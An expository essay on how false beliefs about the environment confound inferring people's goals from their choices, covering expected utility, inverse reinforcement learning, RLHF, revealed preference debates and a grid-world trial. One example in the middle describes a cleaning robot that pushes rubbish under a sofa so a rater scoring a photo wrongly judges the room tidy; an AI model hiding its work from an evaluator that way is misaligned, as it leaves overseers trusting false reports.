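# Beliefs about the environment as a confound in inferring what people value

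## Goals, beliefs and preferences over behaviour

A person takes an umbrella because she dislikes getting wet and thinks it may rain. If either reason were missing, she would leave it at home. Her choice reflects both a goal, meaning something she values for its own sake, and a belief about what will happen, but an observer can't see how much each contributed. The observer sees only a preference over behaviour, which is a ranking of possible actions, and has to infer the goal from it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) points out that the same problem comes up in economics, cognitive science and machine learning. The usual solution is to assume that the person's beliefs are correct. When they are wrong, the observer attributes to her a goal she does not have.

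### Expected utility

Decision theory writes the two ingredients down separately. An act $a$ turns out differently depending on the state of the world $s$, and its expected utility is

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\, u(a,s).$$

The belief is $p(s)$, the probability that the person gives to each state. The goal is represented by the utility $u(a,s)$, which measures how much she values the result of doing $a$ in state $s$. The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with the same umbrella example, and some invented numbers show how belief and utility interact.

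Suppose a dry walk with free hands is worth 10 to her, a walk with the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and a soaking is worth 0. If she thinks the chance of rain is $p$, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of $10(1-p)$, so she takes it whenever $p$ is above 0.2. She thinks the chance is 0.3, which makes leaving it worth 7, so she takes it.

Her neighbour has read the forecast and knows that the chance is 5 per cent. If he supposes that she knows this too, then leaving the umbrella was worth 9.5 to her, and taking it makes sense only if carrying it costs her less than half a point. In fact it costs her two. He has made no mistake of logic and none about the weather, but he has underestimated her dislike of carrying things by a factor of at least four. (She has also done worse by her own standards, with 8 where she could have expected 9.5.)

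Some economists and philosophers have hoped to avoid this by leaving out mental states. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) describes the core of that theory as the view that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour, and names the "argument from belief" as one of the two most common objections to it. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman 2000) argues for abandoning the notion of revealed preference entirely. Hausman thinks its defenders turned a legitimate worry about whether economics is testable into a ban on mentioning anything subjective. The umbrella case supports his view, because the same act implies a different utility for each probability one assumes.

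### States, actions and rewards

Taking an umbrella is a single decision, but researchers model behaviour that involves several steps as a Markov decision process. A winter walk to a shop illustrates the parts of this model.

The walker can be in one of four states: home, a bend in the road, the shop, or a ditch. From home she can take the road, which reaches the shop in two steps via the bend, or a shortcut, which leads straight to the shop unless she slips on ice and lands in the ditch. The walk ends at the shop or in the ditch. The transition model, $T(s'|s,a)$, gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Somebody gritted the shortcut this morning, so the true probability of slipping is zero. A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability that the walker takes action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. For example,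 the policy "always take the road" produces the trajectory home, road, bend, road, shop.

The reward function represents the goal. In this example, the rewards are −1 for each step, 10 for arriving at the shop, and −20 for ending up in the ditch. Someone with these rewards wants to get the shopping done quickly and without injury. The rewards contain no information about ice.

The value function adds up the rewards that the walker can expect from a state onward if she follows the policy $\pi$:

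$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less; in this example it is 1. The corresponding number for a single action is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Taking the road from home is worth −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. Under the true transition model, the shortcut is worth −1 + 10 = 9, so it is better by one point.

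The walker has not heard about the grit. She thinks she would slip one time in three, which makes the shortcut worth ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × (−21) = −1 to her, so she prefers the road by nine points. She would prefer the road at any believed chance of slipping above one in thirty. The reward function is identical in both calculations, and only $T$ has changed. The word "value" is therefore slightly misleading here, because a value function combines what somebody values for its own sake with what they expect to happen. Their preferences between actions depend on both.

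### Two ways of inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning runs the calculation backwards, from observed actions to a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, liken it to revealed preference in economics, except that it deals with sequences of decisions. It cannot start without a behavioural model, a rule for how rewards turn into actions, and they find three in common use. One is optimality: the person always takes a best action. Another, maximal causal entropy, has her maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions unpredictable. The third is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but no action is certain:

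$$\pi(a|s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows she settles on the best action. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) later summarised all three as essentially assuming that the person is noisily optimal, an idea usually called "noisy rationality". Given such a model, an algorithm looks for the reward function under which the observed actions are most probable.

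That works only if the person can demonstrate the task, and few people can demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a non-human shape. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked for comparisons instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game. They picked the clip they preferred, called it a tie, or declined to compare, usually in three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices as a reward function while training the agent, the system that acts, to earn as much of that reward as it could. The contractors had to judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. This general kind of training is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

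To get from choices to rewards, Christiano and colleagues needed a behavioural model too, and theirs was a logistic choice formula. If each trajectory has a score $S$, the probability that a person chooses $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\alpha S(A)}}{e^{\alpha S(A)} + e^{\alpha S(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(S(A) - S(B))}}.$$

The probability that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent for an option that leads by one point and 95 per cent for one that leads by three. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points is used to predict who wins. For two actions, Boltzmann rationality is the same formula with $Q$ as the score. To score clips, Christiano and colleagues used the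 partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Later proposals include what the person expects to be possible or to happen after the clip.

### The matched-beliefs assumption

In inverse reinforcement learning, the person's beliefs about the environment should go in the transition model $T$, which the algorithm needs to compute $Q$, its measure of how good each action looked to her. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, observe that prior work uses the world's true dynamics for $T$ and fits only the reward. They propose that actions which look poor in the real world may be close to optimal under the person's internal model of it, as with the walker on the road.

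Comparisons of clips are less straightforward, because a formula based on partial return has no $T$ in it. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, nevertheless describe RLHF, like inverse reinforcement learning, as assuming that the person and the learning system share one transition model. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead say that beliefs about the environment do not influence someone who chooses by partial return. Their description fits the formula of Christiano and colleagues more exactly. In practice the two descriptions have much the same consequence, because if a belief does affect the choice, the formula can represent that effect only as part of the reward.

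In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) warned that a wrong transition model can make the estimated reward wrong. They credited a 2007 paper with raising the issue and knew of no study of how large the effect is. They treated the reward function, the agent's belief about the dynamics and the real dynamics as three separate unknowns. Skalse and Abate later proved that none of the three standard behavioural models is robust to a wrong transition model. Even with unlimited data, an algorithm built on any of them can return a reward function whose optimal policies differ from those of the true one. Their test is strict because it requires exactly the same optimal policies. They presume that a small error in the transition model does only limited damage, but they did not analyse that case.

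The wider assumption that the person acts more or less optimally is still in use. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe it as a big limitation of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, and they try to relax it for people who are observed while they are still learning about an environment.

### Why random noise does not cover a false belief

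Noisy rationality models allow for mistakes, but they do not adequately account for false beliefs. They treat mistakes as random noise with no consistent direction, whereas a false belief can lead a person to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

Suppose the walker goes to the shop on ten mornings and takes the road every time. An algorithm with the true transition model calculates a value of 8 for the road and 9 for the shortcut. With $\beta = 1$, it gives the road a probability of 27 per cent on any one morning, and ten roads in a row a probability of about two in a million. Adding noise raises the probability of ten in a row to at most one in 1,024, which it reaches at $\beta = 0$, where she chooses at random. No amount of noise in this model makes the worse of two options the more likely one.

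The algorithm therefore gets a far better fit by changing the reward. For example, it could add a bonus of 10 for walking along the road, as large as the reward for reaching the shop, which would reproduce the nine-point lead the walker believes the road has. The resulting reward function predicts what she does each morning almost perfectly but is badly wrong about what she wants. Shaheen and colleagues describe the same error, in which people avoid a safe shortcut that they believe is dangerous and the system learns that they like long routes.

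Skalse and Abate state the limit precisely. If the transition model is right, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds a reward function with the right optimal policies, whatever the pattern of mistakes, provided that the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A false belief strong enough to reverse a choice breaks this condition. More data does not correct the error, because a fixed belief has the same effect each time and so does not average out as random slips do. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the contractor answers at random, which suits lapses of attention but does not help with false beliefs.

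False beliefs are only one source of such errors. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well without identifying what they value.

### What a person can be wrong about

A mistake about the ice on the shortcut is a mistake about how the world works, and most of the formal literature deals with errors of this kind. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic finding that people's intuitions about projectiles underrate inertia. People can also be wrong about the current state of the world. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a man who understands how streets and shops work may be walking towards a noodle shop because he does not know that it is closed. The difference hardly matters to an observer, since in both cases the man expects his steps to lead somewhere that they do not. In a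 randomised trial with 211 participants, Shaheen and colleagues manipulated a belief of this kind, about how slippery the ground was.

Someone judging another agent's behaviour can also be wrong about what the agent did. For example, a householder might rate a cleaning robot from a photograph of a tidy room, unaware that the robot has pushed the rubbish under the sofa. Even if her transition model is flawless, she is scoring a trajectory that never took place.

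The person giving preferences can also be wrong about what the agent can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a quick road along the edge of a cliff or a slow one well away from it. If she expects expert driving, she will prefer the clip of the cliff road. If the car trained on her preference drives clumsily, it may go over the edge. She knows what happens to cars that leave the road, and she saw correctly what the car did in the clip, but she is wrong about the policy the trained car will follow.

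People also mispredict their own behaviour. Evans and colleagues describe a woman who takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop, without foreseeing that she will give in when she gets near it. Her beliefs about the town are correct, and she is wrong only about what she will do. An observer who assumes she foresaw giving in will struggle to explain her route, because if she had, it would not have been the best way to either place.

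These errors are hard to distinguish using only a rater's choices. A rater who rejects the cliff road may think that the car handles poorly or that the surface is loose, or she may simply dislike the car being high up. She would choose the same clip in every case.

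## How a false belief makes a person prefer what defeats their goal

A commuter can walk to the station by a footbridge, which takes 4 minutes, or by the road, which takes 10. She loses 1 point for each minute she walks. She would lose 100 points if the bridge collapsed under her, because the stream is shallow and she would survive, but she would get wet and miss most of the morning. She doesn't care whether she walks on a bridge or a road for its own sake. The bridge is old and creaks, and she believes it has a 1 in 10 chance of collapsing when she crosses, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000.

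If she believes the chance is $p$, the expected costs of the two routes are

$$C_{\text{bridge}} = 4 + 100p, \qquad C_{\text{road}} = 10.$$

If she believes $p = 0.1$, she expects to lose 14 points on the bridge and 10 on the road, so she takes the road and thinks she is 4 points better off. But the true value is $p = 0.001$, which makes the expected loss on the bridge only 4.1 points, so taking the road leaves her 5.9 points worse off. The two routes are equal when $4 + 100p = 10$, or $p = 0.06$. She prefers the road if she believes $p$ is higher than that and the bridge if she believes it is lower.

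Her error harms her only if it is large enough to change her choice of route, and a larger error than that does no further harm. If she put the chance of a collapse at 5 per cent, she would be wrong by a factor of fifty but would still take the better route. At 7 per cent she would lose the same 5.9 points as at 10 per cent, or as if she were certain of a collapse.

### What an observer infers from the road

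Suppose an observer knows the true chance and assumes the commuter knows it too. He sees her pay 10 when she could have paid 4.1, so he has to revise the goal he attributes to her to explain her choice.

He could decide that she likes the road. If walking along it is worth $b$ points to her, the road wins when $10 - b < 4.1$, so $b$ must be more than 5.9. Or he could decide that she dreads a collapse. If a collapse costs her $K$, the road wins when $4 + 0.001K > 10$, so $K$ must be above 6,000, which is sixty times the real figure. (He might also suppose that she hardly minds losing time, but that is the second explanation on a different scale. In both versions a collapse is as bad as more than 6,000 minutes of walking, or a hundred hours.)

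The smallest liking he can infer is 5.9, the same amount of reward she lost through her mistake, because to make a bad choice look like a good one, he has to add at least as much reward as the choice lost. Mistakes that lose more reward therefore lead to larger errors about the goal.

These figures are only lower limits. An observer who also knows how often she takes each route can be more exact. Under the logistic choice formula with $\alpha = 1$, her belief that the road is four points better would make her take it on 98 per cent of mornings. Either a liking for the road worth 9.9 points or a collapse penalty of 10,000 would produce the same frequency.

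Both inferences describe people who could exist. Someone who enjoys the walk by the road could know that the bridge is sound and still be right to avoid it. A courier carrying an irreplaceable manuscript could also know the true risk and be right to take the road. The commuter's habit would suit either of them, but it only gives her a longer walk.

The difference matters once a machine acts on what it has learned. Suppose a navigation system picks routes for the commuter, using correct collapse probabilities and one of the two inferred goals. The table compares its choices with the ones she would make and the ones that would best serve her goal.

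| Situation | Best for her goal | Her own choice | System that learned a liking for the road (9.9) | System that learned a dread of collapse (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge or road, as now | Bridge | Road | Road | Road |
| A safe 4-minute tunnel opens as a third route | Tunnel | Tunnel | Road | Tunnel |
| The road is shut, but a safe ferry takes 12 minutes | Bridge | Ferry | Bridge | Ferry |
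| In another town: a 4-minute bridge with a 1 per cent risk that she knows about, or a 10-minute lane | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge | Lane |

Until the tunnel opens, both systems do what she would have done, so she has no reason to complain. After that, the system that inferred that she likes the road will keep sending her the long way, and she will probably notice.

The other error is harder to detect because the system still predicts everything she does at the familiar bridge, including taking the ferry, which leaves her 7.9 points worse off than the bridge would have. The system multiplies the true risk of 0.001 by an inferred cost of 10,000 and gets 10, the same result she gets by multiplying her mistaken risk estimate of 0.1 by her real cost of 100. Its predictions fail only in the other town, where her belief about the risk is correct. There she would walk up to one extra minute to avoid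 a 1 per cent chance of a fall, but the system predicts she would walk up to 100.

### Preferences over means and over ends

The commuter does prefer the road to the bridge, but only as a means. She wants to arrive soon and dry, and she believes the road is the way to do that. If she learned the true risk, she would stop preferring the road but would still want to arrive soon and dry. Theories that tie a person's good to her informed preferences would therefore discount her preference for the road.

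Hausman argues in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that economics needs both levels, with beliefs connecting them. Without this structure, he says, economists could explain any choice only by saying that the person preferred what she chose. They could not even predict how investors' preferences for a company's shares would change after it settled a lawsuit.

His best-known case against reading preferences straight from choices is Romeo. Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb and thinks she is dead, not knowing that she has taken a potion that imitates death. He doesn't want to live without her, so he takes poison. Since Juliet is alive, he could have run away with her instead. If choice defines preference, Romeo preferred dying to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd. He thought he was choosing between death and a life without her, so the same love that would have made him elope made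 him drink the poison.

Romeo is wrong about which options he has, and the commuter is wrong about how likely an outcome is. Each has a wish that would have led to the right act if they had known the facts, but a false belief leads them to the wrong one.

One way to defend revealed preference theory is to define preference by what people would choose, even if they never face the choice. Hausman responds by imagining that King Charles is given a device with a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red button that takes it out. Nobody can say which button the king would press without knowing what he believes the buttons do, so hypothetical choices depend on beliefs as much as actual choices do.

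Another defence treats "preference" as a technical term. Under economists' weak axiom of revealed preference, a consistency condition, someone who chooses $x$ when $y$ is available never chooses only $y$ from a set that contains both. When choices satisfy the axiom, there is a complete and transitive ranking that puts the chosen options on top, and a defender can say that this ranking is all economists mean by "preference". The commuter's belief is false, but she satisfies the axiom because she takes the road every time.

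Hausman accepts that economists may define their own terms, but denies that they use this definition. When Donald Trump won the 2016 election, shares in private prisons rose, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing them. To explain the rise, an economist has to mention both what investors expected and their preference for higher returns. Nobody can simply choose a higher return, so no choice reveals that preference directly.

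### Describing the options as the chooser sees them

A more promising defence changes how the choice is described. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts what Thoma calls "a limited mentalism", in which economists may use a person's beliefs to say which options she is choosing between, but preference is still defined by what she chooses. Beck reports that Thoma sets two conditions on the description. It must be consistent with what the person believes about the nature and consequences of her actions, provided those beliefs are consistent with one another. It must also include any feature she perceives in the situation if her choice depends on whether she believes that feature is present.

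Describing a choice by the options as the person saw them avoids the absurd conclusion that Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet. He chose death over life without her, and did not see eloping as an option. In an example that Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream, so she chose avocado cream. The commuter chose a 10-minute road instead of a bridge that, as the commuter saw it, had a 1 in 10 chance of collapsing. These descriptions are all correct, and none attributes strange tastes to anyone.

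An onlooker cannot tell what a person believes about their options just by watching them choose. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best. Tony would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. On Thoma's account they made different choices, although an onlooker saw them do the same thing. To find out what Tony believes, the onlooker also needs some assumption about what he wants. Even taking Tony's word for it means assuming that he aims to tell the truth.

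Hausman allows that Thoma can answer this by saying that economists do not need a theory of how to attribute beliefs. That may be enough for an economist who can reasonably assume that shoppers know what they are buying. It doesn't help the observer of the commuter, because he is wrong about what she believes.

Another problem is how much the description of a person's options has to include. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, imagines someone who knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but has mixed them up and takes the petrol. Describing his options as a cup of water and a cup of petrol seems consistent with his beliefs, but it implies that he prefers petrol. A defender could reply that the description must also say which cup he thought was which. It is harder to answer Schwarz's further objection that people often only suspect something, and that how strongly they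 suspect it can decide what they do. The commuter would cross the bridge if she put the chance of collapse at 5 per cent but not at 7, and "a bridge that might collapse" fits both cases, so the description has to include the probability she assigns.

Expected utility theory already allows for false beliefs, and Schwarz uses Leonard Savage's version of it. Crossing the bridge means 4 minutes if it holds, and 4 minutes and a fall if it doesn't. The commuter and an engineer who has inspected the bridge face the same two possible outcomes and differ only in the probabilities they give them. Schwarz points out that this theory does not ignore mistakes, and that the simpler version of revealed preference theory, for choices under certainty, seems to stipulate that people know what they will get. Someone like Romeo would then fall outside the simpler theory rather than refute it. Both points are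 fair to the formal theory, but the observer still has two separate unknowns, belief and value.

Beck challenges Thoma's second condition. The description of the commuter's options has to include the chance of collapse but not the colour of the handrail, and the obvious reason is that she cares about falling and not about paint. Beck concludes that the condition reintroduces information about what motivates a person without calling it that. Thoma's condition does at least have a behavioural test, since one can change a belief and see whether the choice changes. But watching the choice is not enough, because the test requires someone to find out about the belief or intervene on it.

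Even a correct redescription of the commuter's preference leaves out much of what an observer wants to know. An observer who knows only that she prefers a 10-minute road to a bridge with a 1 in 10 chance of collapse can't tell whether she would take the ferry. To predict that, the observer needs to know her beliefs and that she assigns a disutility of 1 to each minute and 100 to a fall. Hausman makes the same point about voting: because the candidates change, past votes help predict the next one only to the extent that they are evidence of what the voter thinks of policies and personalities.

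Both sides hold that an observer needs information about a person's beliefs before drawing conclusions from their behaviour. They disagree about whether "preference" in economics names a mental state or a pattern of choice. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* goes further than Thoma and argues that economic models cannot avoid including mental preferences alongside observed choices.

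### A randomised trial with slippery ground

A notice stating the bridge's true risk could distinguish the commuter from the two people who share her habit. If engineers posted one and everyone believed it, she would cross the next morning. The courier and the person who enjoys the road would carry on as before, since they already knew the risk.

Shaheen and colleagues ran a similar trial, published at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in August 2026. They gave 211 people the same goal and used written instructions to change what they believed about the ground.

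The participants planned routes for an elf called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie on the far side of a grid without falling into a hole. Each of the 20 maps was 6 tiles by 12 and had between 12 and 25 holes. For every map the researchers calculated one policy for stable ground and another for slippery ground, where a tile next to a hole had a 1 in 3 chance of sending Elfie towards it. As with the bridge, the two calculations differed only in the transition model. Both used rewards of −1 for a step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole. The short route past the edges of the holes is best on stable ground, but on slippery ground it is better to keep away from them.

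All participants first saw pictures of a dry, grassy world and an icy one, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one. To provide a baseline, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a plan that ran along the edges and on one that stayed away from them, and drew some routes of their own.

Next came a second random assignment, to one of two texts. One told participants that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe. The other described extremely slippery tiles sloping towards the cliffs. Participants then rated the risk again and gave feedback in three games, in random order, with five scored rounds in each:

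- In the comparison game they picked one of two routes.
- In the correction game they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the "off" game, based on the idea of a person switching a robot off, they placed up to five obstacles, and Elfie's plan had to stop at each one and find another way from there.

The researchers scored each participant's routes by how close they came to the ones suited to slippery ground rather than stable ground. They then used mediation analysis to separate the part of the instructions' effect that runs through the rated risk of slipping from the part that does not. They calculated the first part, called the indirect effect, by multiplying the effect of the instructions on rated risk by the association between rated risk and feedback.

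| Standardised estimate | Grassy pictures | Icy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of instructions on rated risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Association of rated risk with feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Remaining direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The negative signs mean that the reassuring text lowered the rated risk and moved feedback towards the short routes near the edges, even for people looking at ice. Neither interval for the indirect effect includes zero, so in both settings the text changed feedback partly by changing the beliefs people reported.

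Adding the direct and indirect effects suggests that rated risk accounts for about 56 per cent of the total effect with the grassy pictures and 33 per cent with the icy ones. Shaheen and colleagues call this partial mediation and attribute the rest of the effect to pathways that their measure did not capture.

There are three possible explanations for those pathways. The researchers worded the texts as descriptions of the ground so that participants would not simply follow orders, but one text opened with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", which come close to advice on how to behave. The warning may also have made a fall seem worse as well as more likely, which would have changed the goal a little. Or the rating, a five-point answer about a single plan, may have been too crude to record all of the change in belief. The first two explanations would weaken the case that beliefs alone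 changed the feedback, and the third would strengthen it.

The link between rated risk and feedback is also weaker evidence than the effect of the instructions, because the researchers randomised the instructions but not how dangerous each person then judged the edge to be. People who mind falls more may both rate the edge as more dangerous and choose longer routes, which would again mix a belief with a goal. Adjusting for the baseline ratings and routes reduces this problem but does not remove it.

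The effects did not differ significantly between the three games, and Shaheen and colleagues conclude that switching games, for example from comparisons to corrections, would not remove the problem. This is plausible because someone who thinks the edge is deadly has the same reason to avoid it in every game. They also describe the effect as robust to the choice of pictures, but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimated difference between the two indirect effects was −0.267, with an interval from −0.641 to 0.102. That interval includes a gap of 0.6, which would be larger than the whole indirect effect with the icy pictures, so the trial does not show that the two effects are equal.

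It is uncertain how large the effects would be with other people and tasks. Undergraduates made up 81 per cent of the sample, the average age was 20, and 97 per cent of participants had ties to Arizona State University. The trial used one kind of grid world, and its two texts differed about as much as they could. Misunderstandings about a real robot or car would often be subtler. The researchers add that planning a route around danger may be harder than planning a safe one, and they did not test whether difficulty affected the answers.

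The researchers also never let participants see Elfie walk, because a slip or a safe passage could have changed their beliefs partway through. Outside the laboratory, people often do see what happens, which would correct some false beliefs. But Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may stop an agent from ever trying the action that would prove the person wrong. Similarly, the commuter's own caution keeps her from making the crossings that could correct her belief. Twenty-two safe crossings in a row would favour the true risk over the one she believes in by about ten to one.

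The trial shows that beliefs about the ground can change people's feedback. The researchers did not fit a reward function to that feedback, so the trial does not show how wrong a learned reward would be. They cite earlier work by Gong and Zhang, in which ignoring biased beliefs could lead to inferring preferences opposite to the true ones. The trial data are online, so anyone could run a standard algorithm on each group's feedback. Both groups had the same cookie to reach and the same holes to avoid, so if the algorithm returned two different goals, the difference would give an idea of how much of the instructions' effect it had wrongly attributed to what people want.

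## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from goals

The observer at the footbridge saw the commuter make one choice. Suppose he can watch her make many, because roadworks keep changing how long the road takes while the bridge always takes 4 minutes. She uses the road when it takes 10 or 13 minutes, and crosses the bridge when the road takes 15. She switches at 14 minutes, where she is indifferent between the two routes.

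If $p$ is the chance of a collapse as she sees it, and $K$ is what a collapse would cost her, then at the switching point

$$4 + pK = 14, \quad\text{so}\quad pK = 10.$$

The observer has learned only the product of her belief, $p$, and her dislike of falling, $K$. She actually has $p = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, but somebody with $p = 0.001$ and $K = 10{,}000$ would also switch at 14 minutes, and so would somebody with $p = 0.5$ and $K = 20$.

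Watching her for longer does not separate $p$ from $K$. Under the logistic choice formula with $\alpha = 1$, the probability that she crosses when the road takes $L$ minutes is $1/(1+e^{-(L-4-pK)})$, which again depends on $p$ and $K$ only through their product. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, up to differences that do not matter. Her route choices therefore identify $pK$ but not $p$ or $K$ individually.

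A bet with known odds on the same loss would tell the two explanations apart. Suppose she has to spin a wheel with a hundred equal slots, one of them black, and jump into the stream if it stops on black. She can avoid the spin by walking some extra minutes. The risk is the same as at the bridge in the other town, so the commuter would again walk up to 1 minute and somebody with $K = 10{,}000$ up to 100. The observer can now work out $K$ and divide 10 by $K$ to get $p$.

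He has to assume that she believes the wheel is fair, since otherwise he has only replaced one unknown probability with another. He also has to assume that a jump from the bank is as bad for her as a fall from a breaking bridge, which may be false if the fright is much of what she minds.

### Measuring belief with bets

In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Frank Ramsey starts without assuming that the person accepts any stated odds. He uses an event she does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin toss. The observer could offer the commuter two bets. In one she walks 5 minutes on heads and 15 on tails, and the other reverses these times. She would rather walk 5 minutes than 15, so if she does not mind which bet she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. The observer learns this probability without knowing how much she dislikes walking.

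He can then use the coin to measure what she values. If she would as soon walk 50 minutes for certain as take an even chance of a fall, a fall is as bad for her as 100 minutes of walking. (This assumes that every minute is equally unpleasant, which he could test with more coin bets.) Once he has the values, he can measure her belief in anything else. Suppose she is indifferent between an outcome worth $a$ for certain and a bet that is worth $b$ if some event happens and $c$ if it does not. Then $a = pb + (1-p)c$, so

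$$p = \frac{a-c}{b-c}.$$

In the bridge example, the 14-minute road gives $a = -14$, a collapse gives $b = -104$ and a safe crossing gives $c = -4$. The formula returns 0.1, the probability she assigns to a collapse.

Leonard Savage infers beliefs more directly in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by comparing bets that have the same prize. Suppose the commuter can choose between two bets. One wins her a coffee if the bridge collapses under an empty test cart, and the other wins her the same coffee if somebody draws a black ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she is indifferent between them when ten of the balls are black, she thinks the collapse has a probability of 0.1. The value of the coffee cancels out because it is the same in both bets, and her dislike of falling doesn't affect her choice because the cart is empty.

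Savage proved that if a person's preferences between bets satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one utility function (except for the choice of its zero and unit), for which she always prefers the bet with the higher expected utility. One axiom requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she chooses to bet on. The proof also relies on an easily overlooked condition about utility.

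### A prize whose value depends on what happens

The coffee cancels out only if it is worth the same to her whether or not the bridge collapses. The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation.

Suppose a man thinks a woman he loves has an even chance of surviving, and that money would mean nothing to him if she died. He can bet on her survival or on a fair coin, with a prize of £100 either way. The bet on survival has a 1 in 2 chance of giving him money he can enjoy. The bet on the coin has only a 1 in 4 chance, because he has to win the toss and she has to live. So he bets on survival, although he thinks it is no more likely than heads. He would value that bet as highly as a gift of £100, since the gift too is worth having only if she lives. Anyone who inferred his beliefs by Savage's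 method would conclude that he is certain she will survive.

The algebra behind this is short. If utility can depend on the state $s$ as well as on the prize $x$, the expected utility is a sum of terms $p(s)\,u(x,s)$. For any positive numbers $k(s)$,

$$p(s)\,u(x,s) = \big[p(s)\,k(s)\big] \cdot \left[\frac{u(x,s)}{k(s)}\right].$$

Once the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the person on the right makes exactly the same choices as the person on the left. Her choices therefore fit any probabilities that rule out the same states. The commuter's $pK = 10$ is an example, where the state is a collapse and $k$ shifts weight between how likely it is and how bad it is.

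Savage avoids the problem by letting utility depend only on the prize. His axioms require the person to rank prizes in the same order in every state, which an observer can test. But they cannot guarantee that each prize is worth the same in every state. Someone for whom everything is worth twice as much on rainy days would still rank coffee above tea whatever the weather. The single set of probabilities that Savage derives therefore depends partly on how he chose to write utilities down.

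The assumption is safe for a coffee and a test cart, but much less so when the event is an illness, injury or death, which can change how much a person values everything else.

Donald Davidson, a philosopher who ran experiments on decision making in the 1950s, thought that the problem went beyond betting. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), he compared choosing an act, which depends on what a person wants and believes, with accepting a sentence as true, which depends on what it means and what the person believes. An interpreter cannot work out the beliefs or the desires first, so he has to attribute them together and judge the result by how well it makes sense of everything the person says and does.

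Davidson argued that interpretation can't begin unless the interpreter takes most of the other person's beliefs to be true, a principle he called charity. The matched-beliefs assumption is an extreme version of it. Under charity, an interpreter can conclude that the commuter is wrong about the bridge if that makes better sense of her as a whole, whereas the observer assumed she was right about everything. But charity includes no rule for identifying which of her beliefs is false.

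### The same problem in economic data

Economists face this problem in data on people's purchases, education and jobs. Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that such data often fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. A school-leaver who does not go to university may dislike studying, or may underestimate what graduates earn. Economists have usually chosen between such explanations by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's expectations match the true probabilities. Manski doubted that teenagers know the financial return to a degree when the economists who study it disagree, and he recommended asking people in surveys what they expect.

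He also used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. Suppose a player with £10 to divide offers £5. She may value fairness, or she may care only about her own money and think that £5 is sure to be accepted but £2 would be refused more than three times in eight. She would then expect to make less on average by offering £2 than by offering £5. Experimenters who assume that she knows how often people refuse may conclude that she values fairness when she only overestimates the risk of refusal.

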